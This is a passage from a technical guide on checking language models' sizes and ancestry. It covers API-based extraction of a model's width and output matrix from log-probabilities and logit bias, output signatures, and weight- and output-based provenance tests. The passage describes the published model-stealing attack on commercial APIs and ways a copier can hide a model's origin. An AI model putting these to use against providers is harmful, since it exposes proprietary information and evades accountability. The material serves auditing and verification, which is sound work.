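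- total: 32 layers with eight experts each, plus attention, routers, normalisation and embeddings, come to 46.7 billion weights;
- active: the same sum with two experts per layer comes to 12.9 billion.

The total parameter count is lower than the 56 billion that the model's name suggests, because the experts share everything outside the feed-forward blocks. The total can be calculated from the tensor list, but the active count also depends on how many experts the router picks, which is set in the configuration. If a model card lists 13 billion parameters and the files hold 47 billion, the 13 billion may be the active count.

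### Inferring the width from output scores

A customer of a hosted model usually sees only text. Some services also return scores for possible next tokens, and with enough of these the customer can work out the model's width, one of the figures in its configuration.

Just before choosing a token, the model has a list *h* of *d* numbers, where *d* is the width. It multiplies this list by the output matrix *W*, which has one row for each of the *v* tokens in the vocabulary. The result, *Wh*, is a score for every token. Llama 3.1 8B produces 128,256 scores from 4,096 numbers, so every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of *W*. If the width were two and the vocabulary three, all possible outputs would lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. Llama's outputs lie in a 4,096-dimensional subspace of a 128,256-dimensional space.

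To measure the width, *d*, a tester collects the list of scores the model produces for each of many prompts and counts how many lists are independent, meaning that no combination of the others reproduces them. The count rises with each new prompt until it reaches *d*. Because of rounding errors, later lists are never exact combinations of earlier ones, so in practice the tester calculates how much the scores vary in each independent direction and looks for a sudden drop after direction *d*. Services usually return logarithms of probabilities instead of raw scores, but these differ from the scores only by a constant within each list, which the tester can remove.

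Two teams published this method in March 2024. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested it on six open models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) and measured the width of five to within one dimension. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of the true 768 because the model's outputs use only 757 dimensions.

They then measured OpenAI's commercial models, although the service returned only the five highest token scores. It also let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The team boosted four tokens at a time into the top five, compared their scores with that of the token that would normally rank first, and subtracted the boost. They found that OpenAI's ada has a width of 1,024 and babbage 2,048, at a cost of about $1 and $2 respectively. OpenAI confirmed both widths and the team's result for gpt-3.5-turbo, but asked them not to publish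 the gpt-3.5-turbo result.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) published an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In nearly 6,000 outputs, the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. This measurement sets only an upper limit on the model's width. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, since developers favour powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would have raised the count.

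Like the other sizes, width can contradict a claim but hardly confirm one. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-8B and Mixtral all have a width of 4,096, although Mixtral is about six times as large as the others. Finlayson and colleagues estimated from gpt-3.5-turbo's width that it had about 7 billion active weights, but noted that the total could be much higher if it used a mixture of experts. A provider can also fake a larger width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 by adding random dimensions to its last layer that were too weak to affect its predictions.

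*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) extends the idea from single tokens to whole passages. It examines tables of the probabilities that a model gives to many continuations after many openings. These tables can also be approximated using far fewer independent directions than their size allows. This pattern doesn't follow from the narrow last layer, so it doesn't provide another way to measure the model's width.

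### Signatures in the scores

The position of the slice differs from model to model, so it can also identify which model produced a list of scores. In 2024 tests, Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one checkpoint of Pythia-70M, a small research model, did not lie in the slices of the checkpoints just before and after it. But anyone who has collected enough outputs to find the slice can invent scores that lie in it.

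*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a signature that is harder to fake. Nearly all current models scale *h* to a standard length before the last multiplication, which places it on a sphere. Multiplying by *W* stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, so genuine scores lie on its surface as well as in the slice. The test needs only one complete list of scores. When it was applied to outputs from Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B, Olmo 2 7B and OpenAI's gpt-oss, each output was always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude.

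To forge this signature with known methods, an attacker must first work out the ellipsoid, which takes *d*(*d* + 3)/2 outputs, or 8,394,752 for a width of 4,096. According to the 2025 paper, the queries would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and by its rough extrapolation, the computation for a typical 70-billion-weight model would take thousands of years. This difficulty protects only closed models, because anyone can work out an open-weight model's ellipsoid from its published weights and fake its outputs.

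The order of the tokens, without any scores, is also enough to check a model's output weights and find its width. A narrow model can't rank its vocabulary in every possible order. With seven tokens and a width of three, one random matrix allowed only 352 of the 5,040 orders. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) check a ranking by searching for any *h* that would produce it from a given output matrix. If none exists, the ranking came from different weights. They prove that constructing a matrix to fit a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time, though typical cases might be easier.

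These signatures identify an exact set of output weights but do not reveal a model's ancestry. In a 2026 test, none of the 100 full rankings still fitted the model after one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001. Storing the weights at lower precision had the same effect. A match is therefore strong evidence of identity, but a failure could mean that the host is serving either an honestly quantised copy or a different model.

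### What providers now withhold

These tests need far more output than the large providers offer. OpenAI and Google restricted their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them before publication, and access has narrowed since. In July 2025, Google announced scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*), but the Gemini 3 models no longer return them. A developer who asked about this on Google's forum was told the change was intended (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Anthropic's compatibility service for programs written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for scores and for logit bias, according to its documentation (Anthropic, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*).

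OpenAI's support for log-probability scores varies by model. A discussion on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them. Users there still obtained some scores from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, in several cases with reasoning switched off. OpenAI does not allow users to switch off reasoning on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so this method probably won't work on them.

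Services that still return scores return too few of them. The largest request in that discussion was for the top 20 tokens, but Finlayson and colleagues needed the order of the top 2,481 to distinguish the open model Olmo 3 8B from its own instruction-tuned version. If a service allows banning tokens, a customer could build a longer ranking by repeatedly banning the top token and asking again, but that takes one query per place in the ranking. A company that hosts an open-weight model for a client can more easily provide full scores, and the client can ask for them in the contract.

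### What outputs do not reveal

With full access to scores, these methods recover at most the model's width and its output matrix, and the matrix only up to an unknown linear transformation. In Llama 3.1 8B, that matrix holds 6.5 per cent of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers behind it. They cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server recovered the sizes of a model's hidden layers, but an ordinary customer has no such access.

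No known test can establish a model's number of layers, feed-forward width, number of heads or total number of experts from its outputs alone. A buyer who needs to verify those figures for a closed model has to get the provider to show the model's files to someone the buyer trusts.

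## Comparing weights to find a common ancestor

Two models with identical tensor shapes may be parent and child or unrelated, and comparing their weights can usually show which. The checker needs both models' weight files and comparison software. The best methods can recognise a descendant after trillions of tokens of further training, but a similarity score cannot show which model came first.

### Why related weights stay alike

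Two separate training runs start from unrelated random weights, and training doesn't make their corresponding weights more alike, because the units within a layer are interchangeable. (A unit is one of the numbers a layer calculates, along with the weights that produce it.) If two models each learn a unit that responds to French text, it might be unit 17 in one model and unit 9,204 in the other, so comparing the two units numbered 17 would show no similarity.

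Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and usually changes each one only slightly, so each unit stays in the same position as in the parent.

Models trained separately don't look related, even when they share the same design and data. For *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained two 7-billion-weight models on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They compared the models at four points in training, the last after 18 billion tokens, and found no sign of a relationship.

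The simplest measure of likeness is cosine similarity. It treats each model's weights as a long list of numbers and calculates

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers. The result is 1 if the lists are proportional, −1 if they are exact opposites, and close to 0 if they are uncorrelated.

A parent model with only four weights might have the values (2, −1, 3, 1), and a fine-tuned copy might have (2.1, −0.9, 2.9, 1.1). Their dot product is 14.9 and the product of their lengths is 14.92, so their cosine similarity is 0.999. A separately trained model with weights (1, 3, −1, 2) has a cosine similarity to the parent of −2/15, or −0.13.

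With four weights, chance can easily produce a large cosine. The cosine between two lists of n independent random numbers centred on zero typically has a size of about 1/√n. A query matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 × 4,096 weights, so two unrelated matrices of that size would typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. Trained weights aren't perfectly random, but a cosine of even 0.1 across a whole matrix would need explaining.

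### Why a direct comparison can fail

Interchangeable units also make weights harder to compare. If someone moves a unit to another place in its layer and rearranges the weights applied to its output to match, the model's outputs don't change. In the example above, the parent's own four weights in the order (−1, 2, 1, 3) have a cosine of only 0.13 with the original list. Rescaling has a similar effect, since one matrix can be scaled up and the next scaled down to compensate. *FNF* (2026), which presents a fingerprint based on how models function, notes that such changes can hide a copied model from a direct weight comparison without altering its architecture or outputs.

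Good methods therefore measure quantities that these changes don't affect, or undo the reordering before comparing. Among early methods, HuRef compared products of weight matrices, and REEF compared two models' activations on the same text. Newer methods have mostly surpassed both.

### Five signals in Cisco's tool

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit takes two models and produces a score from 0 to 1. It first compares their configurations. If that does not settle the matter, the tool calculates five signals from the weights:

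- *Embedding anchor similarity.* The tool picks a set of tokens and calculates the cosine between every two of their embedding rows within one model. It does the same in the other model and correlates the two tables of cosines.
- *Embedding norm distribution.* It measures the length of every embedding row and compares the two histograms. According to Cisco, these lengths reflect how often words occurred in training.
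- *Norm layer fingerprint.* It joins the small normalisation tensors into one list per model and takes the cosine. Fine-tuning barely changes these tensors.
- *Layer energy profile.* It measures the overall size of the weights in each layer and correlates the two curves from the bottom of the network to the top.
- *Weight-value cosine.* It compares corresponding layers. Cisco's announcement describes a direct comparison of weight values, while the software's documentation describes a cosine between statistical summaries of each layer, which would be less specific to one training run.

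Several of these quantities, such as the length of an embedding row, stay the same when someone reorders the units. The tool combines the signals into a weighted average called the identity score. If it can't calculate a signal, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, it leaves that signal out and gives the others more weight.

Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and counted any score above 0.70 as a match. The tool classified 107 pairs correctly. It recognised every ordinary derivative, including quantised copies and models that another organisation had fine-tuned and renamed. It also rejected every unrelated pair that merely shared a tokenizer. The four errors involved extreme changes, either distilling a model with 12 layers and a width of 768 into one with 4 layers and half the width, or rebuilding the vocabulary for further training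 in a specialised field. Because both changes produce related models, the tool seems to have missed 4 of the 55 related pairs and raised no false alarms.

That is a good result, but accuracy on new pairs is likely to be somewhat lower, because Cisco used the same 111 pairs to decide how much each signal should count, favoring those that best separated related from unrelated models. The benchmark also has a single cut-off, while the software reports a "Weak Match" from just above 0.65 to 0.75 and a "High-Confidence Match" above that. A pair at 0.68 would count as unrelated in the benchmark but as a weak match in the software.

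### The architectural shortcut

Cisco's announcement contradicts itself about what configurations can show. It warns that a configuration file cannot reveal copied weights, but later says the tool can confidently classify two models as related if their specifications are identical.

The tool puts each pair of models into one of three tiers. Tier 1 is for pairs whose architectures match exactly, tier 2 is for models of the same family whose dimensions also pass a check, and tier 3 is for all other pairs. In tiers 1 and 2, the tool bases the final score on the configuration alone and returns "Confirmed Match" whatever the weights contain. The identity score decides the verdict only in tier 3.

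Zhu and colleagues collected 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, including six that developers had trained from scratch. Only 69 of the 210 possible pairs had a common ancestor, so a checker who treated the shared architecture as proof of a relationship would be wrong about the other 141.

Cisco's tool correctly separated OpenLLaMA from Llama 2, although the two have the same architecture. Under the documented rule, there are two possible explanations. The configuration files may differ in some detail, such as the maximum text length, that sends the pair to tier 3, or Cisco may have scored the benchmark on weights alone. If the first explanation is correct, the tool could still fail on two independent models whose configuration files match.

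A checker can avoid the problem by relying on the identity score and treating "Confirmed Match" as a statement about architecture. Chang and colleagues, two of whom work for Cisco, did this in their study of NVIDIA's models, using only the weight-based score and leaving out the one that depends on configurations. The shortcut is useful for sorting a large collection quickly, as long as someone compares the weights before accusing anyone.

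### Comparing singular values

Another way around the reordering problem is to compare the matrices' singular values. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts, ordered from largest to smallest. Reordering or rotating the units changes the directions but leaves the singular values the same.

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces GhostSpec, a method based on this idea. It needs only the two sets of weights, with no training data or test prompts. For each layer, GhostSpec multiplies the query matrix by the key matrix and the value matrix by the attention output matrix. It compares these products because someone can rescale the individual matrices, for example by doubling the queries and halving the keys, without changing their product.

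GhostSpec then calculates the singular values of each product, keeps the largest ones and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. The distance between two layers is the average squared difference between their rescaled values. If the models have different numbers of layers, GhostSpec pairs the layers in order, choosing the pairing with the lowest total distance after adding a penalty for each skipped layer. Finally, it converts the average distance into a similarity score.

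The method works because fine-tuning mostly affects the small singular values. In a preliminary test on separate attention matrices, the average squared difference between Llama 2 7B and four fine-tuned versions was 0.0002, compared with 0.0183 for four unrelated models.

The main test had 55 pairs, based mostly on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987. F1 combines missed relatives and false alarms into one figure, and a perfect score is 1. A quicker version, which compares only how the singular values change from layer to layer, reached 0.973. Wang and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise F1 on these same pairs, so both scores are best cases.

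A reordered copy of Llama 2 7B, effectively the same model, scored 0.976, as did a merged model and one expanded with extra experts. Two versions pruned to 2.7 and 1.3 billion weights scored 0.905 and 0.889. The unrelated Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.000, but OPT-6.7B, an older model that Meta trained separately, scored 0.503.

GhostSpec also gives a worryingly high similarity of 0.78 for Llama-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B, which come from different companies and have no documented link. Qwen2.5-14B and its own programming version score only 0.87. Singular values leave out the directions in which each matrix acts, so reordering does not change them. But those directions also hold most of what distinguishes one training run from another, and the singular values of two unrelated models can fall off in much the same way. A high GhostSpec score is a good reason to run another test, but I would not base an accusation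 on it alone.

### Matching the units first

*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) undoes the reordering before comparing the models, which keeps more of the detail. The method uses the embeddings, query matrices and key matrices of both models, and it has three steps.

1. It finds the tokens that both vocabularies contain and looks at their embeddings. Each position across the model's width now has a long column of numbers, one per shared token. The method calculates the cosine between every column in one model and every column in the other.
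2. It pairs the columns so that the total similarity, ignoring signs, is as high as possible. This is an assignment problem, like giving each of 4,096 workers a different job, and a standard algorithm solves it exactly. The method also notes which columns have had their signs flipped.
3. It applies the same pairing to the query and key matrices, compares them layer by layer and averages the results.

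The comparison in the third step uses centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For two matrices X and Y whose rows correspond, and whose columns each have an average of zero, the basic linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squares. CKA ignores rotations of the columns and changes of scale, so the method doesn't have to work out whether anyone has rotated the query units. It does need the rows to be in the right order, and the pairing provides that. Zeng and colleagues use a corrected version that removes a bias in small samples. A comparison takes under 30 seconds on one consumer graphics card.

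The test covered 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of change: supervised fine-tuning, continued pretraining, reinforcement learning, pruning, adding image or audio abilities, and "upcycling", which turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. The 90 unrelated pairs were all the possible pairings within two groups of ten separately trained models, one group with about 7 billion weights per model and the other with about 13 billion. The method separated the related pairs from the unrelated ones perfectly, and the highest similarity between unrelated models was 1.5 per cent. With thresholds that allowed 1 per cent false alarms, HuRef identified 87 per cent of the related pairs and REEF identified 30 per cent.

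The 60 pairs include Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was made from it with a trillion tokens of further training. This is the hardest link in the ancestry of NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B. Zeng and colleagues report a score 178 standard deviations from the average unrelated pair, equivalent to a similarity of about 50 per cent. HuRef's score for the same pair was only 0.28 standard deviations from its own average for unrelated pairs, so it could not distinguish the two models from unrelated ones. The programming version of Qwen2.5-7B was still about 38 per cent similar to the original after 5.5 trillion tokens of further training.

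The method came closest to failing after severe pruning. A 1-billion-weight Llama model pruned from an 8-billion-weight one had a similarity to it of roughly 4 per cent, 12 standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs. That is still higher than the 1.5 per cent maximum for unrelated pairs, but slightly more pruning might have brought it within their range.

### Testing for independence

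A similarity of 4 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models score that high. Zhu and colleagues compute a p-value, the probability of a match at least as close as the one observed if the two models had started from independent random weights.

The argument again relies on units being interchangeable. Under ordinary training methods, every ordering of the units in a layer is equally likely, so a checker can shuffle one model's units and get a version that training was just as likely to produce. If the models are unrelated, the real ordering should match the other model no better than the shuffled ones do. If it matches better than all of 99 shuffled copies, the p-value is 0.01.

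Getting a much smaller p-value this way would take a huge number of shuffles, so Zhu and colleagues also devised a faster test. It matches each feed-forward unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, again by solving an assignment problem. Unit 1 should match unit 1, unit 2 should match unit 2, and so on if the models are related, while the matches should be in random order if they aren't. A standard formula for rank correlation converts the degree of order into a p-value, and a second standard formula combines the results from all the layers.

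On the 21 Llama-style models, this test gave all 69 related pairs a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷, about the smallest number the software could store. The related models included Llemma, which its developers made by training a Llama 2 model on 750 billion more tokens. For Llama 2 7B and four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. An extremely small p-value is very strong evidence of a link, but it doesn't measure how much of one model came from the other.

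The guarantee holds only if both models have the same architecture and nobody has reordered the units after training. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues offer a more robust test, which also requires running some text through the models. In most current models, each feed-forward unit combines the outputs of two matrices, so any reordering has to affect both in the same way. The test matches units between the models using one matrix, matches them again using the other, and checks whether the two sets of matches agree. The result behaved like a p-value on the 141 unrelated pairs and was almost zero for every related pair, though it is not mathematically guaranteed to be a p-value.

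This version can also trace parts of a model to their source. Meta has said it pruned Llama 3.1 8B to make Llama 3.2 3B. The test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers had supplied the smaller one's 28. It also showed that the 8,192 feed-forward units kept in the first layer came from throughout the original 14,336. A layer-by-layer comparison indicated that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid with a different design, probably shares embeddings and some attention matrices with Mistral 7B.

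The null hypothesis concerns only the starting weights. A student model that began from its own random weights counts as independent of its teacher, even if it learned everything from the teacher's answers, so a high p-value doesn't rule out distillation. Cisco's Constitution would classify that student and teacher as linked.

### What each method can withstand

The four test sets differ, so the headline accuracies are not directly comparable. The results for particular changes are more useful for choosing a method. A dash means the method was not specifically tested on that change.

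| Change | Cisco | Wang and colleagues (GhostSpec) | Zeng and colleagues (AWM) | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long further training | Detected, except with a rebuilt vocabulary | Detected; Llemma scored 0.95 | Detected in all ten pairs, up to 5.5 trillion tokens | Detected after 750 billion tokens |
| Pruning | — | Detected; lower scores of 0.89 and 0.90 | Detected in all ten pairs, one of them narrowly | Detected by the robust test, layer by layer |
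| Added layers or experts | — | Detected; scores of 0.98 | Detected in all ten pairs with added experts | Shared parts detected in a hybrid model |
| Merging | Detected for merged adapters | Detected; scores of 0.98 | — | — |
| Rebuilt vocabulary | Missed | — | — | — |

Merging is relatively easy to detect because people usually merge models that already share an ancestor, and the merged weights stay close to that ancestor. The average of two unrelated models of similar size would also have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each, but it would rarely work because the two models' units don't correspond.

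Rebuilding a model's vocabulary mainly weakens methods that use embeddings, such as Cisco's tool, which takes two of its five signals from them. AWM uses only the tokens that both models share, so added tokens should have little effect, but it would have little to compare if the vocabularies had few tokens in common. GhostSpec doesn't use embeddings, so it should still work, though this hasn't been confirmed.

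Most benchmarks also contain many ordinary fine-tuned models, which almost any method can recognise. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SeedPrints* that such tests can give a false sense of safety. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) gives an example, in which a model trained on web pages was trained further on either children's stories or computer code. The existing methods tested largely measured how similar the new text was to the old, so a switch to code could hide a true descendant. A method that looked for traces of the random starting weights still recognised the lineage.

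Someone determined to hide a model's origin can combine several changes, and no benchmark covers every combination. Large changes tend to damage the model or require expensive retraining, which limits how far a copier can go. Still, failing to find a link is weaker evidence than finding a clear match, especially if the supplier had a reason to hide the link.

### Which model is the parent

Cosine similarity and the other scores described so far give the same result whichever model comes first in the formula. A high score between models A and B could mean that A is the parent of B, that B is the parent of A, or that both descend from a third model. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish a parent and child from two models with a common ancestor.

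Adding a third model to the comparison can show which model is in the middle of the family, but the similarity scores don't show which came first. Suppose that B resembles both A and C more closely than A and C resemble each other. B could be the parent of both, or the middle generation in a chain from A to C or from C to A.

Size can help show which of two related models came first. If a small model's units all match units in a larger one, the small model was plausibly made by pruning the larger one. But developers also enlarge models by copying layers and adding experts, so the small model may have come first. Investigators usually determine the direction of descent from release dates, signed files, saved training checkpoints and the developer's own statements. Chang and colleagues likewise take it from release documentation, not from their similarity scores.

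In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to test the parent–child relationship itself. Besides the two models' weights, their method requires the claimed parent's owner to supply a set of test inputs and the weights from which the parent's own training began. The method also has to learn from model pairs whose relationship is already known.

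From the parent's weights θ_P, the child's weights θ_C and the parent's starting weights θ₀, the method constructs a third model with weights

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

This artificial model is meant to represent what the child lost or changed during fine-tuning. The method runs all three models on the same inputs and turns their responses into vectors. A small trained network then combines the vectors of the child and the artificial model. If the combination closely matches the parent's vector, the method accepts the claim of direct descent.

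In families of small image classifiers, true parents mostly scored between 0.83 and 0.88, grandparents between 0.54 and 0.57, and great-grandparents between 0.39 and 0.45. Unrelated models scored below about 0.20. Shang and colleagues tested the method on published derivatives of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. It identified 97 per cent of related pairs in the Llama family and 99 per cent in the Qwen family, with false-alarm rates of 2 and 1 per cent.

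For the language-model test, the researchers used the finished Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point, because Meta has not published the random weights from which it trained the model. They treated Llama's first-generation derivatives as the parents and tested whether the method would reject false claims that a grandparent or another close relative was the parent. The results are good evidence that the method can distinguish a parent from a grandparent, but it is less clear how well it would detect that someone had swapped a parent and its child. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers pruned language models heavily, although the pruning also damaged the models.

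In most disputes, the main obstacle will be that the starting weights are missing. A company accused of copying has little reason to hand over its early checkpoints, though a developer who trained a model from scratch could use them as evidence. Anyone training a model can prepare by saving the starting weights and a few early checkpoints, and by publishing their hashes before release.

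## Tracing a model's family from its outputs

If a supplier keeps a model's weights private, an outside checker can only send the model prompts and study its outputs. This is enough to recognise many fine-tuned copies of known models, although the evidence is less specific than a match between weights.

### Asking the model what it is

The simplest test is to ask the model for its name, but this works badly. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists 14 open-weight models that gave a wrong answer. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered DeepMind, and Falcon-40B-Instruct answered OpenAI.

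A language model can't look up its own history. It generates its name like any other text, from patterns in its training data and from the prompt. The company that runs it can put any name in the system prompt, a hidden instruction that comes before the user's message. Training data can also lead to a wrong name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) links one form of identity confusion to data that mentions popular services and other models. A developer who fine-tunes a model on ChatGPT's answers may also include some in which ChatGPT gives its own name. Wrong answers therefore tend to name famous companies. *STEMMA* (2026), which tries to confuse models about their identity, found that most models that misnamed their maker gave companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

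Newer models identify themselves more accurately if nobody interferes. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes 320 trials with four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None gave its exact version, but they named the right family in 314 trials. However, a supplier who wants to hide a model's origin has good reason to interfere. An answer that agrees with the supplier's claim is therefore almost no evidence for it, though one that contradicts the claim is a reason to run a proper test.

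### Counting matching next tokens

A fine-tuned model often continues a sentence with the same token as its parent. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test with five steps:

1. Collect prompts. The researchers used incomplete sentences of five to twenty words, such as "The surgeon prepared the instruments for a delicate". They avoided openings like "To be or not to", which almost any model would finish in the same way.
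2. Send every prompt to the suspect, to the candidate parent and to several control models that are clearly not the suspect's ancestors. Record the most likely next token each time. If the service adds randomness, repeat the prompt and take the most frequent token.
3. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the candidate agree. Do the same for the suspect and each control.
4. For each control, use a z-test (a standard test for comparing two proportions) to check whether μ is higher than the control's share by more than chance would explain.
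5. Tighten the thresholds to allow for the number of comparisons. Declare a link only if the candidate beats every control.

Here is an example with invented counts for 1,000 prompts and three controls:

| Compared with the suspect | Matching tokens | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate parent | 520 | | |
| Control A | 430 | 0.00003 | 0.05 |
| Control B | 410 | 0.0000004 | 0.025 |
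| Control C | 350 | below 10⁻¹³ | 0.017 |

All three p-values are below their thresholds, so the test finds a link. With only 100 prompts and the same rates of agreement, the candidate would have 52 matches and control A would have 43. The p-value for that comparison would be about 0.10, and the test would not find a link.

Now suppose the checker adds a fourth control, with 510 matches out of 1,000. The p-value for the new comparison is about 0.33, so the result becomes negative even though the suspect agrees with the candidate as often as before.

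Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on two collections from Hugging Face. The first had ten base models with 1 to 4 billion weights and 100 fine-tuned derivatives. The second had 57 smaller base models and 383 known parent–child pairs. With 3,000 prompts per model, precision (the share of links the test reported that were correct) was 90 to 95 per cent, and recall (the share of real links that it found) was 80 to 90 per cent. These figures are for the harder version of the task, in which the checker doesn't suspect a particular parent and the test picks the most similar model from the whole collection.

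Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision. In a statistical test, a larger sample normally reduces both false negatives and false positives, but here it made the test sensitive to weak similarities that had nothing to do with descent.

A checker can use fewer queries by choosing prompts carefully. The researchers picked each prompt from 64 random candidates, favouring those on which the known models disagreed. Five hundred prompts chosen this way did about as well as 3,000 random ones, but the test lost its formal statistical guarantee.

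*Witness Overlap* (2026) applied the method to a newer collection of 160 derivatives and 16 base models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The method found 146 of the 160 true links and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

The test identifies at most one parent, which is a limitation for merged models because they have more than one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to return a set of models that should include every true ancestor with a chosen level of confidence.

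### Choosing the controls

The result depends heavily on the controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent on the first collection and below 10 per cent on the second, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. Two separately developed programming models will agree more often than either agrees with a general chatbot, so if all the controls are chatbots, that ordinary similarity looks like descent. Conversely, including a control that itself descends from the candidate can hide a real link.

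Even a large set of controls can lead to a false match if it leaves out independently trained models that closely resemble the suspected parent. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared two research models, Pythia-1.4b and Pythia-1.4b-deduped. They have the same design, but their developers trained them separately, the second on a copy of the first one's dataset with duplicates removed. The two models agreed on 79.8 per cent of prompts, whereas one fine-tune of Pythia-1.4b agreed with it on only 77.1 per cent. None of the ten controls, taken from Nikolić and colleagues' first collection, exceeded 65 per cent. The test therefore gave a p-value of about 0.00001, wrongly indicating that one model was derived from the other.

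Another model trained on the same data would have been a better control. For a suspected copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a checker could use Qwen2.5-14B, which comes from the same company but doesn't share the 7B model's weights. Many developers have no second model like this, and without one the checker can't tell how much of the agreement comes from the training data.

Models can also give similar outputs because they learned from the same teacher model. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen and Llama models may well give similar answers, although their weights come from different companies. A count of matching tokens doesn't show whether the similarity comes from shared weights, shared data or a shared teacher, and a licence dispute or a ban often depends on which it is.

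### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues' test can distinguish models that share weights from models that share only training data. It relies on models retaining text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their data, so two models trained separately on the same text process it in different orders, while a derivative keeps a faint trace of its parent's order.

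The tester takes a random sample of passages from the suspected parent's training data, with a record of when each one appeared, and calculates the probability the suspect assigns to each passage. Some passages are more predictable than others for any model, so the tester divides these probabilities by those of an independent reference model. The tester then calculates the rank correlation between these ratios and the training order. If the suspect has no connection with that training run, any correlation is due to chance, and a standard formula gives the p-value. A badly chosen reference model makes the test less sensitive, but it doesn't cause false positives as long as it is independent of the training run.

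The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. The main part of the paper gives 100,000 tokens for Pythia models and 5 million for the OLMo family. The appendix gives 100,000 *sequences* of 64 tokens for Pythia (6.4 million tokens) and 1 to 5 million sequences for OLMo (64 to 320 million tokens). The appendix figures are more plausible, because elsewhere the paper budgets 64 million tokens for a typical test. It estimates that this would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

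Of 41 fine-tuned models, all but a handful had p-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. The three clearest failures had lost much of their parent models' ability to predict ordinary text. The trace was still detectable in an OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, though detecting it took 256 million tokens of queries.

The test found no link between the two Pythia models that the token count had wrongly matched. It also found no trace of the deduplicated data's order in a larger model, Pythia-2.8b-deduped, which instead matched the order of the original data with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. Its developers had apparently published the wrong model under that name.

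The test is harder but still possible when a service returns only text. The tester can give the model the start of each passage and check whether it produces the passage's next token. With 3 million passages and one attempt at each, this gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B.

Sometimes there is only a body of text from an unknown model, with no chance to query it. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two approaches:

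- Counting short phrases that the text shares with different stages of the training data. This took over a million tokens to give a median p-value below 0.05, even for an unmodified model.
- Retraining the last part of the suspected parent on reshuffled data, then checking whether the original predicts the text better than the retrained copies do. For a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but results varied widely. In experiments with very small models, this approach stopped working after fine-tuning on about 1 per cent as much data as the original training used.

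The main obstacle is that these tests require the order of the parent model's training data. An outsider who suspects a Qwen or DeepSeek ancestor can't run any of them unless Alibaba or DeepSeek supplies that order. A company that accuses another of copying its model has those records, and it could disclose part of them, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that a third party can repeat the test. A low p-value would still not prove that the accused model was built from the parent's weights, because a student trained on the parent's answers also depends on the parent's training run.

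### Identification by chosen prompts

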